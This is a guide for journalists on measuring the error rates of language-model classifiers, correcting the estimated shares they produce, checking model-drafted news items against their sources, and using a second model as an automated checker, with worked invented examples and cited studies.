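The five disclosures don't include which kind of error the model made, and a reader needs to know that to judge a share. An invented collection of 10,000 posts shows why. It does not represent the Post's analysis, in which the share of race posts was much lower than the flagged share below. Suppose 5% of the posts are really about race, and the model has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 94%, meaning that it correctly leaves unflagged 94% of the posts that are not about race.

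| | About race | Not about race | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 570 | 970 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,930 | 9,030 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The model labels 9,330 posts correctly, so its accuracy is 93.3%, lower than the 95% a program would get by flagging nothing. It flags 9.7% of the posts, almost twice the true share of 5%, and only 400 of the 970 flagged posts are about race, a precision of 41%. The model wrongly flags 6% of the posts that are not about race, but there are 19 times as many of these as posts about race, so the 570 false alarms outnumber all 500 true cases.

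A model with the same accuracy can also undercount. If recall were 20% and specificity 97.2%, accuracy would still be 93.3%, but the model would flag only 3.7% of posts. False alarms and misses partly cancel out, so the flagged share can be wrong by at most the error rate, here 6.7 points in either direction. An error of that size would hardly affect a claim that half of somebody's posts are about politics, but it could invalidate a claim that one in 20 are.

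palewi.re's *9. Evaluation*, a lesson from a class that teaches journalists to classify data with language models, has a real example. The model sorted the names of payees into bars, restaurants, hotels and others, and was right on 93% of 168 test items. It labelled eight payees as bars, and only two of them were. An older type of machine-learning program put every payee under "Other" and still scored 67%, because two-thirds of them belonged there.

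A reporter who knows recall and specificity can work back to the true share. The flagged share consists of the true cases that the model caught and the false alarms:

flagged share = recall × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

With the invented numbers, the true share is (0.097 + 0.94 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.94 − 1), or 0.037 / 0.74, which is 5%. This result is very sensitive to specificity. If specificity were 92%, the same 9.7% would mean a true share of 2.4%, and if it were 96%, the true share would be 7.5%. A random sample of 400 is too small to distinguish these cases reliably, because it measures specificity only to within about 2.4 points.

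Readers can roughly check the Post's errors using its published figures. If race posts made up 6% of the recent posts and a little over 2% of the earlier ones, they were about 3% of the whole collection. False alarms can't outnumber flagged posts, so if the 400 posts were a simple random sample with 7% errors, more than half of those errors were probably misses, and the true share was higher than the story reported. Alternatively, the journalists may have added extra race posts to the test set or removed false alarms by hand after the test. Adding race posts is a good way to test a model, but it would mean that 93% is not its accuracy on the whole collection. The journalists didn't explain in the method note how they chose the 400 posts. A newsroom should add that to the five disclosures, along with the four counts in the table above.

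The finding that the share increased over time is less vulnerable to such errors than the 6% figure. With a recall of 80% and a specificity of 94%, a real rise from 2% to 6% would appear as a rise from 7.5% to 10.4%, so constant error rates make an increase look smaller. Errors could produce a false increase only if their rates changed, for example because Musk began to write about subjects that the model often mistook for race. Labelling a separate sample from each period would show whether the error rates had changed.

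### Why 400 random items may hold too few cases

If 5% of posts are about race, a random sample of 400 will contain only about 20 of them. A model that finds 16 of the 20 has a measured recall of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%. In the class example, the model found both bars in the test, a recall of 100%, but with only two cases the true recall could be as low as 16%.

A stratified sample makes better use of the same work. The reporter divides the collection into groups and takes a random sample from each, with more items from the groups where true cases or misses are likely. In the invented collection, suppose a looser prompt picks out 1,000 unflagged posts as possible misses, and these contain 80 of the 100 posts the model missed. The reporter could divide the 400 labels as follows.

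| Group | Posts | Labelled | True cases found | Each labelled post stands for | Estimated true cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 970 | 100 | 41 | 9.7 posts | 398 |
| Unflagged, picked out by a looser prompt | 1,000 | 100 | 8 | 10 posts | 80 |
| All other unflagged posts | 8,030 | 200 | 0 | 40 posts | 0, but possibly up to 120 |

The reporter now has 49 true cases to learn from instead of 20, and estimates a total of 478, close to the real 500. The estimate needs the weights, because without them 49 out of 400 would suggest that 12% of posts are about race. Most of the remaining uncertainty is in the last row, where, by the rule of three, up to 1.5% of the 8,030 posts, or about 120, could still be about race. Estimated recall is 83%, but it would be 67% if that group held 120 cases.

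Reviewers can also group documents by origin. The California team tests its models on samples with cases from every year and every type of agency. A model that reads one sheriff's typed reports well may fail on another's scanned handwriting, and an average over the whole collection could hide the failure.

### When the people labelling disagree

All of these figures assume that the human labels are right. The Post's journalist argues in the IRE article that journalists determine the truth, so the model is wrong when it disagrees with them. This makes sense for a category that the newsroom defines, such as "about race", but not for a matter of fact. In palewi.re's *10. Improvement*, the next lesson of the class, the human label for the payee Sottovoce Madero was "Other", but the model correctly identified it as a restaurant, which is in Buenos Aires.

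Where a category calls for judgement, two people should label the same items without seeing each other's answers or the model's. The percentage on which they agree can mislead in the same way as accuracy. Suppose two reporters each mark 20 of 400 posts as about race, and 14 of these are the same posts. They agree on 388 posts, or 97%, but on only 14 of the 26 that either of them marked. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, adjusts for agreement by chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning agreement no better than chance. Two people who each marked 5% of posts at random would agree on 90.5% of all posts, so kappa here is (0.97 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.68.

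Low agreement often means the definition is vague. The Post's category included posts about majority-white countries "potentially losing their character", and two careful readers could easily disagree about whether a post on immigration to Sweden fits. The reporters should discuss the disputed posts, write down a rule, add it to the prompt and then label new posts.

Some categories will remain hard to label. For *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science. Agreement between people, on a measure similar to kappa, was 0.86 for sorting sentences from British party manifestos by issue, but only 0.26 for judging the politeness of posts from a question-and-answer site. The researchers found no correlation between human agreement on a task and the risk that a model's labels would lead to a wrong conclusion, but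 they had removed the items on which people disagreed, so the result applies mainly to clear cases.

A newsroom may ask a third person to settle the disagreements. But mistakes that both labellers made stay in the evaluation set, because nobody looks at those items again. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) propose that an expert also check a random sample of the items on which the labellers agreed. If they agreed on 370 of 400 posts, the expert could recheck 37 of them. One wrong label among the 37 would suggest about ten among the 370. In experiments with simulated data and Wikipedia comments, combining the expert's decisions with the ordinary labels reduced the typical error by 10 to 17% compared with using the expert's decisions alone.

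### New test items after a prompt change

Reporters usually improve a prompt by reading the model's mistakes. The class instructor noticed that the model struggled with names containing both "bar" and "restaurant", and added a line telling it to choose "Restaurant". Revising the prompt this way is good practice, but the class then measured the improvement on the same test items. The score will tend to rise on those items because the instructor wrote the rule to fix mistakes found in them, and it may not rise as much on the rest of the data.

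The IRE article's advice to adjust the prompt or try other models until the accuracy is good carries the same risk. Suppose a reporter tries ten prompts, each with a true accuracy of 92%, on 400 items. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best score would average about 94% through luck alone. Prompts tend to fail on the same items, so the real effect is smaller, but it always inflates the best prompt's score.

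The solution is to hold some items back for a final test. A reporter who labels 600 random posts can use 200 to improve the prompt and leave the other 400 untouched until the prompt is final. If the test goes badly and the prompt has to change again, the next test needs new posts, because the 400 have now helped shape the prompt. Examples inside the prompt must not come from the test posts either. If a company replaces the model but the prompt stays the same, the reporter can reuse the old test posts but has to run the test again.

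### Correcting the model's share

A random evaluation set can also be used to correct the share itself. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, do this by subtracting the model's average error on the labelled items:

corrected share = model's share in the collection − (model's share in the sample − people's share in the sample)

In the invented collection, the model flags 9.7% of the 10,000 posts. If it flags 39 of the 400 labelled posts and people find 20 true cases, the difference is 4.75 points and the corrected share is 4.95%. The 95% margin is:

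1.96 × √(variance of the model's errors / labelled items + variance of the model's labels / all items)

That comes to about 2.6 points. A reporter who ignored the model and counted 20 true cases among 400 would get a smaller margin, 2.1 points. *PPI++* (2023) identifies this weakness and refines the method to give the model's labels less weight when they are poor. Here the best weight is about 0.4, which reduces the margin to 1.8 points. The model's 10,000 labels then reduce the margin as much as about 160 extra human labels would.

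Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) developed a related method, design-based supervised learning, in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. It starts with a predicted label for every document. If a person has also labelled the document, the method adds the human label minus the predicted one, divided by the document's chance of being selected for human labelling. If people label one post in 25 and find a false alarm, that error counts 25 times, to account for similar errors in posts nobody checked. The method works with stratified samples as long as the newsroom knows every document's chance of selection and none is zero.

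The table compares the options for the invented collection. Each one after the first uses 400 human labels.

| Method | Expected estimate | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged share without correction | 9.7% | Not meaningful, because the estimate is 4.7 points too high |
| Formula with recall and specificity | 5% | 3.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, original version | 5% | 2.6 points |
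| Random human labels without the model | 5% | 2.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, refined version | 5% | 1.8 points |
| 200 flagged and 200 unflagged posts, weighted | 5% | 1.5 points |

The stratified sample does best and needs only a spreadsheet. Its margin is rough because 200 unflagged posts would contain only about two true cases. For a margin of one point, a reporter would need about 1,800 random human labels without the model, or about 1,350 with the refined correction. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for calculating how many labels are needed, and warns that people who treat the model's labels as true will plan for too few. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out that the correction also requires predictions made independently of the labelled items, which is another reason not to tune a prompt on the evaluation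 set.

Researchers have tested these methods on actual model labels. In one test by Egami and colleagues, an older open model detected misinformation with 77.6% accuracy, and its estimate of the share of texts containing misinformation was off by 9 percentage points. Correcting the estimate with 100 expert labels removed that bias. Most of the improvement came from the expert labels, though, since the typical error was 5.0 points with those labels alone and 4.3 with the correction.

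Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared both corrections on four datasets, with labels from models including DeepSeek v3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, both gave more accurate estimates than the expert labels alone. The design-based method usually did better, but on a misinformation dataset it did worse than the expert labels alone, and the researchers could not find out why. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. The tests estimated relationships between several features of a text, which is harder than estimating a single share.

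Journalists often want to know whether two groups differ, for example whether one party's politicians post about crime more than another's. Baumann and colleagues tested 2,361 comparisons of this kind with 18 models available by 2025, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. In about 31% of cases, even the best models' labels led to a wrong conclusion about whether the groups differed. Newer models probably make fewer labelling errors, but model performance explained only a small part of the risk of a wrong conclusion. The best predictor was how close a result came to the usual threshold for statistical significance. Near that threshold, error rates approached 70%.

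False findings stayed at around 10% when the researchers used 100 human labels and no model, but were 30 to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. The corrections brought false findings down to the normal level, but also made the analysis miss up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences. A newsroom that finds a narrow difference using a model's labels should therefore label more items by hand before reporting it. It should also not treat a corrected result of "no clear difference" as proof that the groups are alike.

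## Checking a drafted text against its sources

Comparing a draft with its source takes seven steps:

1. Split the draft into separate claims.
2. Find the passage in the source for each claim.
3. Compare every quote word for word with the recording or document.
4. Recompute the numbers.
5. Check names, dates and who said what.
6. Test each interpretation, such as a statement about a cause or a motive.
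7. Read the source for what the draft leaves out.

### A worked example

Suppose the city council votes on whether to keep its bus company, here called Hartwell Transit. A model drafts this 80-word item from a staff memo and a recording of the meeting:

> The city council voted 6–3 on Tuesday to extend its school bus contract with Hartwell Transit by one year. The extension will cost $4.6 million, 15% more than the current contract. Hartwell hired 12 drivers last summer, which cut complaints about missed buses by a quarter, from 120 to 90 a term. Council member Omar Lind voted against the extension. "I don't trust this company," he said. Transport director Dana Ruiz said no other company could start work by September.

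The item contains a false quote, an overstated interpretation and an omission.

The reviewer starts by splitting sentences into separate claims, because a sentence can be partly right. The third sentence makes five claims: Hartwell hired 12 drivers, it did so last summer, complaints fell from 120 to 90, this was a drop of a quarter, and the new drivers caused it. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways a real citation can misrepresent its source into nine categories. One of these, "partial evidence", covers sources that support only part of a claim. A reviewer who checks whole sentences may find the complaint figures in the memo and also approve the claim about what caused the drop.

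Next, the reviewer writes down where the source covers each claim.

| Claim in the draft | Passage in the source |
|---|---|
| The council voted 6–3 for one more year | Recording, 1:52: the clerk counts six in favor and three against, including Lind |
| $4.6 million, 15% more | Memo, page 1: $4.6 million, compared with $4.0 million now |
| 12 new drivers last summer | Memo, page 3: 12 drivers hired in July and August |
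| Complaints fell from 120 to 90 a term | Memo, page 3: 120 in the spring term, 90 in the autumn term |
| The new drivers caused the fall | Memo, page 3: staff "cannot yet say" why complaints fell, because the city also cut four of its 40 routes |
| Lind: "I don't trust this company" | Recording, 1:31: "I don't trust these figures, and the company shouldn't mind us checking them" |
| Ruiz: no other company could start by September | Recording, 0:47: "Nobody else could start by September" |

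Finding the source passage for a claim can be slow because models paraphrase. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use language models for their own work. One of them searched a paper for the model's phrase, "mind perception theory", and found nothing until they shortened it to "mind perception". Names and figures usually make better search terms. If the reviewer can't find a supporting passage, the claim has to be cut unless the reporter has another source for it.

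### Quotes and numbers

Readers expect words in quotation marks to be exactly what the speaker said. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), which tests programs that look for false legal citations, allows an ellipsis to stand only for omitted text and treats a quotation as false if any visible part of it doesn't appear in the original. This strict rule also suits journalism. Lind's quote fails, since it joins words from two halves of a sentence and turns doubt about figures into distrust of a company. The reviewer should check quotes against the recording, not an automatic transcript.

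Models often alter quotes when they aren't told to copy them exactly. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) includes a small test with ten interview transcripts. The researchers asked models to list parents' concerns in the parents' own words, but did not say that quotes had to match exactly. Only 46.9% of GPT-5.4's quotes and 40.6% of Gemini 3 Flash's matched the transcripts exactly. Ignoring differences in punctuation raised both figures to 59.4%, so about four in ten quotes had different wording. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 95%.

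One accurate quote is little evidence that the next is accurate. In the study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues, a participant who had received inaccurate quotes before looked one up and found its two parts in separate sentences of the same paragraph. The participant accepted it and didn't check the next two quotes. Under the strict rule, even the quote they checked would have failed unless an ellipsis marked the gap.

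The numbers in the bus item are correct. The new price is 4.6 / 4.0 = 1.15 times the old one, and a fall from 120 to 90 is 25%. But recomputing them also helps a checker notice the four routes that the city cut. At the old rate of three complaints per route, the remaining 36 routes would have produced 108 complaints, so the cuts alone could explain 12 of the 30 complaints by which the total fell.

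### Attribution, interpretation and omission

The reviewer then checks the spelling of names against an official list, checks the day against a calendar, and confirms that the text attributes each statement to the right speaker. The text needs to attribute Ruiz's statement to her because she is defending the city's decision and the newsroom hasn't asked other bus companies whether she is right.

To test an interpretation, the reviewer looks for a sentence in the source that draws the same conclusion. The memo has no such sentence and expressly leaves the cause open. The item can report that complaints fell after Hartwell hired drivers and the city cut routes, and that staff don't know which change mattered.

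Last, the reviewer goes through the memo and recording from start to finish, checking the parts that the draft doesn't cover. At 1:44 in the recording, the council adds a condition that lets the city cancel with 30 days' notice if Hartwell sends an invoice without a signed route log. The memo doesn't mention this because staff wrote it before the meeting. If the draft omits the condition, readers who remember the audit may think the council ignored it.

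Longer drafts may take more time to check against their sources. CJR's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025) compared four chatbots with human writers at summarizing local government meetings. In summaries of about 200 words, every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the human writers, with more facts and almost no hallucinations. In summaries of about 500 words, the models included only about half as many facts as the human writers did. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, are now old.

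### Why plausibility is a poor test

An editor who read only the bus item would probably miss all three errors in it, because they sound plausible. A council member who votes against a contract may well distrust the company, and more drivers should mean fewer missed buses.

Many users judge a model's output by how it reads. In the survey for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of those who had experienced hallucinations named poor content quality as the main sign. They could report only the hallucinations they had noticed, so the survey can't show how many well-written ones they believed. In a study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues, researchers checked selected points in summaries of papers they knew, but often accepted summaries of papers they had not read, where they were less able to notice mistakes.

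Reading for plausibility can also catch errors in the source. If a typing error in the memo gave the price as $46 million, comparing the draft with the memo would confirm the wrong figure, but an editor who knows the city's budget might question it. Reading for plausibility works best as an extra step after the comparison.

### "Not Wrong, But Untrue"

A plausibility check would miss most of the errors found in one test of document-based answers. For *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. In July and August 2025, they put five queries to ChatGPT with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents and cites them.

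The queries ranged from very broad to very specific:

- the dominant arguments for banning TikTok
- a summary of the discussion in the five most comprehensive documents
- what the court cases contained about executive orders and the threat to national security
- a comparison of one Supreme Court case with a *Washington Post* article about it
- the arguments for a ban in that case, point by point, with testimony, data and page numbers

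The researchers ran each query on 10, 100 and 300 documents. ChatGPT accepted no more than 100, so it gave ten answers and the other tools gave 15 each. One of the researchers then checked all 40 answers sentence by sentence.

| Tool | Answers | Answers with a hallucination | Share | Average number of hallucinations in a faulty answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10 | 4 | 40% | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 | 6 | 40% | 4 |
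| NotebookLM | 15 | 2 | 13% | 3 |
| All three | 40 | 12 | 30% | 3 |

The paper's results section swaps the counts for ChatGPT and Gemini, giving them as 6 of 15 and 4 of 10. Recomputing the share of hallucinations that the researchers rated "alarming" confirms the table's counts. The table implies 36 hallucinations, and the five rated "alarming" are 14% of them, as the paper reports. The swapped counts would give 31 hallucinations and a share of 16%.

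The tools added descriptions of documents that nothing in the text supported, such as that an article was "written for a general audience". They also dropped attributions, presenting a senator's opinion at a hearing as a fact about TikTok. Fewer than half of the hallucinations were wrong names or figures. Half of the hallucinations were moderate, meaning false but plausible. In one of the alarming cases, ChatGPT presented a ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, a motive that the source it cited did not mention.

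Hagar and colleagues conclude that reviewers should check interpretations as rigorously as facts. They recommend asking whether a document makes an argument or only mentions the topic, who made a claim, and whether the text supports what the model wrote about its audience or purpose. Reviewers still have to check quotes and numbers. Several hallucinations in this test contained invented quotes, as did some of the newspaper articles that Russell and colleagues checked.

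The researchers treat their rates as a rough guide because the rates come from one topic and few answers. NotebookLM's lower rate may be partly luck. If all three tools were equally reliable, a gap at least as large as the one between 2 of 15 and 10 of 25 would occur about 15% of the time.

### How errors spread when a system combines documents

Some reporters can't upload leaked or confidential files to a company's servers. In the companion study *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom* (September 2025), Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert tested three small models that these reporters could run on an ordinary laptop. Their system summarizes the collection and plans five to seven searches. It then writes a report with citations on each search, screens the reports for relevance and coverage, and merges those that pass into a final summary.

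One collection held 64 articles and reports on AI's environmental impact. The other held 292 documents about Donald Trump's golf course near Aberdeen, such as building permits and legal filings. The researchers checked each claim in the search reports and calculated a hallucination index that counts a minor hallucination as 1, a major one as 2 and a critical one as 3. The table gives averages per search report.

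| Model | Collection | Claims that a cited passage supports | Hallucination index | Citations that lead nowhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | AI and environment | 95% | 1.83 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | AI and environment | 100% | 8.57 | 10% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | AI and environment | 92% | 22.50 | 0% |
| Qwen 3 14B | Golf course | 98% | 1.00 | 0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Golf course | 100% | 1.50 | 0% |

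Gemma could not process the golf course collection because the laptop ran out of memory. GPT-OSS did well on that collection but badly on the environmental one, where it often referred to documents and facts it had not found in its search. The researchers suspect that it drew on its training data, which probably contained much more about AI's electricity use than about Scottish building permits. If so, reviewers should be especially suspicious when the subject is well known. All of GPT-OSS's citations led to real passages, so a check for broken citations would not have caught these errors.

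The system had no step for correcting errors, so a false statement in a search report passed unchanged into the final summary. Merging reports could also create errors. Qwen, the most reliable model, added two severe hallucinations and one invalid citation when it combined its reports on the golf course. The reviewer has to check the original material to find both kinds of error, as with a summary of a faulty transcript.

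More recent systems, some of which use much stronger models, have the same problem. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced mistakes through three systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. They counted hallucinations and missing or incomplete citations as mistakes. The components that summarized or excerpted one document at a time made mistakes in 1 to 15% of the cases sampled. A component of Nvidia's AI-Q system that summarized all the documents from a search together made mistakes in 62% of cases. The component that assembled AI-Q's final report introduced 85% of the mistakes in it, and about 30% of those were hallucinations.

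The share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7% when that component was given the original excerpts instead of another component's notes. These rates are uncertain because an automated judge classified the sentences, and its labels matched human labels on only 76% of 50 test sentences. Still, the pattern suggests that a draft based on one report needs less checking than one that combines 20, and that reporters should have a model summarize documents one at a time where they can.

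### What citations do for a reviewer

A citation to a page or passage saves the reviewer from searching for it. With 300 documents to search, a reviewer without such citations may give up before checking every claim. But the reviewer still has to read the cited passage, because a real citation may not support the claim.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports from the web. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39 to 77% of the cited claims. Support also fell as the models searched more, from 79% with at most two tool calls, such as a web search, to 17% with up to 150 for GPT-5.4, and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures may be too low, because the software assumed that a citation covered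 all the uncited sentences before it, and another model judged the support. Even so, a reviewer who only checked that the link opened and the title fitted would have approved most of the unsupported claims.

Asking the model for exact quotes from the source helps, but the quotes often don't fully support the claims. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models 222 questions about medical guidelines and requested a verbatim quote after every claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied one for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of them. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%. Most of the remaining quotes supported part of the claim.

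When Zhang and colleagues searched the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, they found full support for many more of its claims, raising the fully supported share to 85.1%. In most cases where a quote had not fully supported a claim, the claim was sound but the quote was too short. A reviewer who finds that a quote doesn't support a claim should read the surrounding text before deleting the claim.

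People also cite sources wrongly. Liu and colleagues mention a 2015 review of medical papers that put the total rate of such errors at 25.4%. A reporter's own footnotes therefore deserve the same check.

Citations also can't show what a draft leaves out. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) describes a report that cites real books and quotes them accurately, but uses only the material that fits one narrative. The bus item could have a correct citation after every sentence and still omit the cancellation clause.

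Finally, people often don't open the sources. In *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), 372 people wrote a short essay with a chatbot that showed each of them about 26 citations. They had to cite at least four sources, but on average they opened a source to read it only 1.2 to 4.5 times, depending on how the screen displayed the citations. The participants were paid volunteers, and journalists may be more careful. Ding, Facciani and colleagues also found, in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even random ones.

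A newsroom can ask reviewers to note the exact words in the source that support each claim. This requires them to find the passage, whereas they could copy a page number from the model's citation without opening the source.

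## Running an automated check before the human one

A second model can do part of this comparison before a person starts. VG, Norway's largest newspaper, publishes about 200 articles a day, and a model proposes headlines, search terms and similar details for them. A second model checks these suggestions, and a journalist then checks whatever gets through. In some newsrooms an editor checks it too. Trattner reports that in October 2026 the second model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system.

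The automated check comes first because it is the cheapest. It doesn't replace the journalist, and it does not count as human review under EU rules.

### What the second model is given and asked

The second model needs the same source material as the first. To check the 80-word bus item, it would need the staff memo and a corrected transcript of the meeting. Without them, it could only judge whether the item sounds plausible.

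An automated check also needs a narrow question. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, gave six models a source, a text based on it and a definition of an unsupported claim. Each model had to say whether the text contained such a claim and attach a probability. Five of the six worked as decision models, which pick one of several fixed answers instead of writing prose. They replied in well under a second and cost at most a tenth as much as an ordinary language model.

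Models check summaries poorly when asked about the whole text at once. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), three models, including GPT-5.4, gave the right verdict on only 69 to 70% of 400 summaries, where guessing would have scored about 50%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a system that splits a text into parts, puts each part to two or three models and accepts a contradiction only if two of them agree. It was tested on 558 summaries of news articles, 57 of which contained something the article didn't support. The system caught 33 of the 57, while one of its models, judging each summary as a whole, caught 21. Typical errors that only the full system caught were two sides swapped, a wrong time and a writer the article never named.

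The full system also rejected about 25 sound summaries, while the single model rejected 13. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the full system. Because there were only 57 faulty summaries, the system's true catch rate could be from about 45 to 71%.

To find omissions, the second model needs a separate question, such as which important points in the source are missing from the draft.

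### Retry, warning or block

A newsroom also has to decide what happens when a text fails. The program can retry by asking the first model for a new version, which takes no one's time. If it retried every rejected text, then at VG's rejection rate 200 articles would take about 240 attempts, and five or six articles a day would fail twice. It makes sense to pass those to a person, because repeated failure may mean that something is wrong with the source. But because the first model keeps producing versions until one passes, the errors that reach the journalist are increasingly the kind that the second model can't recognize.

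A program that issues warnings marks suspect sentences and leaves the decision to the reviewer. The German magazine *Der Spiegel* has a large fact-checking department that still can't check every article. According to the Online News Association's *Case Study*, its fact-checkers paste an article into a tool that highlights possible errors and supplies sources for checking them. The Belarusian newsroom Zerkalo tried to build an AI proofreader into its content management system, the software in which journalists write and publish. A built-in check can run on every article without anyone having to remember to paste the text. Aliaksandra Pushkina's *Building an AI proofreader at Zerkalo* (The Fix, 2026) presents the experiment as evidence that models can already help with some editorial work, while other parts still depend on people.

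A block stops the item until somebody overrides it. Blocks suit tests with a clear answer, such as whether every quote appears word for word in the transcript, which an ordinary program can check without a language model. Numbers are harder to test. Hobbs and Hinson's system has a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source, and it rejected 107 supported claims while catching 29 unsupported ones. A correct number can fail such a test if it was calculated from the source. In the bus item, 15% doesn't appear in the memo, although it follows from the two prices given there. A warning would be better here, since a block would stop nearly four sound claims for every faulty one.

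### Why a rejection rate is not a catch rate

VG's second model rejected one in six attempts. That rate doesn't measure how many rejected attempts were faulty, or how many faulty ones passed. Two hypothetical checkers, each given the same 600 attempts, show how much those numbers could differ.

| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty attempts | 120 | 120 |
| Faulty attempts rejected | 90 | 30 |
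| Sound attempts rejected | 10 | 70 |
| Rejection rate | 1 in 6 | 1 in 6 |
| Catch rate | 75% | 25% |
| Faulty attempts passed on | 30 | 90 |

A rejection rate of one in six doesn't show that the automated check works, because a program that rejected every sixth attempt without reading it would have the same rate. If the rate rises to one in four, the model writing the text may have become worse, or somebody may have made the checking model's instructions stricter.

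To measure the catch rate, people have to label a sample of the rejected attempts and a sample of those that passed. The labels should also record the type of error, because a second model may reject a headline for being too long, and a newsroom that counted this as a caught error would overestimate its protection against false statements.

### How well models find unsupported claims

Measured catch rates come mainly from researchers' tests, and they vary widely even among checkers with similar overall scores. Liu and colleagues used 2,675 texts that six older models had written from supplied sources. Three checkers tied at about 82.6% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty texts caught and the share of sound texts passed. GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% of the faulty texts and wrongly flagged 28.8% of the sound ones. Perplexity's Decider missed 31.5% and wrongly flagged 3.2%,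 while Jev, from the company TypeSafe, missed 20.6% and wrongly flagged 14.4%.

The table applies these rates to 100 hypothetical summaries, 20 of which contain one error each, and assumes that a reviewer needs two minutes to dismiss each false alarm.

| Checker | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Time spent on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 18.8 | 1.2 | 23.0 | 46 minutes |
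| Jev | 15.9 | 4.1 | 11.5 | 23 minutes |
| Perplexity Decider | 13.7 | 6.3 | 2.6 | 5 minutes |

Switching from Decider to GPT-6 Sol would catch about five more errors and take 41 more minutes, or eight minutes per extra error. That is worthwhile for court reports but perhaps not for football results. The time per extra error also rises as drafts improve. If only five of the 100 summaries were faulty, the switch would catch about one more error and take about 49 more minutes.

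Having people review only the verdicts the checker is unsure about may save a newsroom time, but it can miss most of the checker's mistakes. Across the five kinds of error that Liu and colleagues tested, GPT-6 Sol was at least 90% confident in 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its mistakes.

Detection also depends on the type of error. *LongNovel* (2026) tested models on summaries of novels and found that the models were best at detecting invented events and wrong numbers. GPT-5.2 had the highest catch rate for wrong numbers, at 83%. Wrong time order and false causes were generally the hardest to detect. News reports are much shorter than novels, but the pattern suggests that a model would be more likely to detect a wrong contract price in the bus item than the unsupported claim that new drivers reduced complaints.

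An automated checker can also miss claims that the source doesn't mention. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) tested seven models on claims about court decisions. Llama 3.3 70B recognized only 45% of the claims that were absent from the decision, while Gemini 3 Flash did far better. All seven accepted at least 89% of the supported claims, so a newsroom that tried them only on correct drafts would see little difference between them. Hagar and colleagues found claims of this kind, such as invented motives and audiences, in answers about TikTok, so a newsroom should test for them when it chooses a checker.

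### How often models make the same mistakes

A second model helps only if it catches errors that the first one makes, but models tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common. A model used to grade others overrated those less accurate than itself, especially models from the same company.

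Adding more models helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Their combined votes were equivalent to about two independent votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions and the best single model on 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

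Not all of these tests resembled checking a draft against a source, but Liu and colleagues found similar results when the models had the source. A vote among the three best decision models detected unsupported text less well than the best model alone. Consulting a second model only on the best model's least certain verdicts raised balanced accuracy from 82.7% to 84.6%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If the first accepts a share *p*₁ of false claims and the second a share *p*₂, then:

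share accepted by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two checkers' misses, which is 0 when the misses are independent. Suppose there are 20 errors and each checker catches 60% of them. If their misses are independent, 16% of the errors, or 3.2 on average, would get past both checkers. If ρ is 0.36, that average rises to 4.9.

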